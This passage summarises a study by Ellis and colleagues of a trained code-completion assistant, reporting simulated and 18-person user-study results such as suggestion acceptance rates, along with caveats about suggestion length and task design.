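In tests with a simulated programmer, one version of the assistant more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to try their assistant and an untrained one that could suggest up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Of the 18, 78% said they would rather use the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of the code they accepted from it. More people found its suggestions relevant, but this difference was not statistically significant.

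The trained assistant made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so people may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less. A continuation needed a total probability of only about 6% in the study with people, compared with at least 80% in the simulation. All the tasks were short programming problems in which the person's goal was to pass a fixed set of tests.
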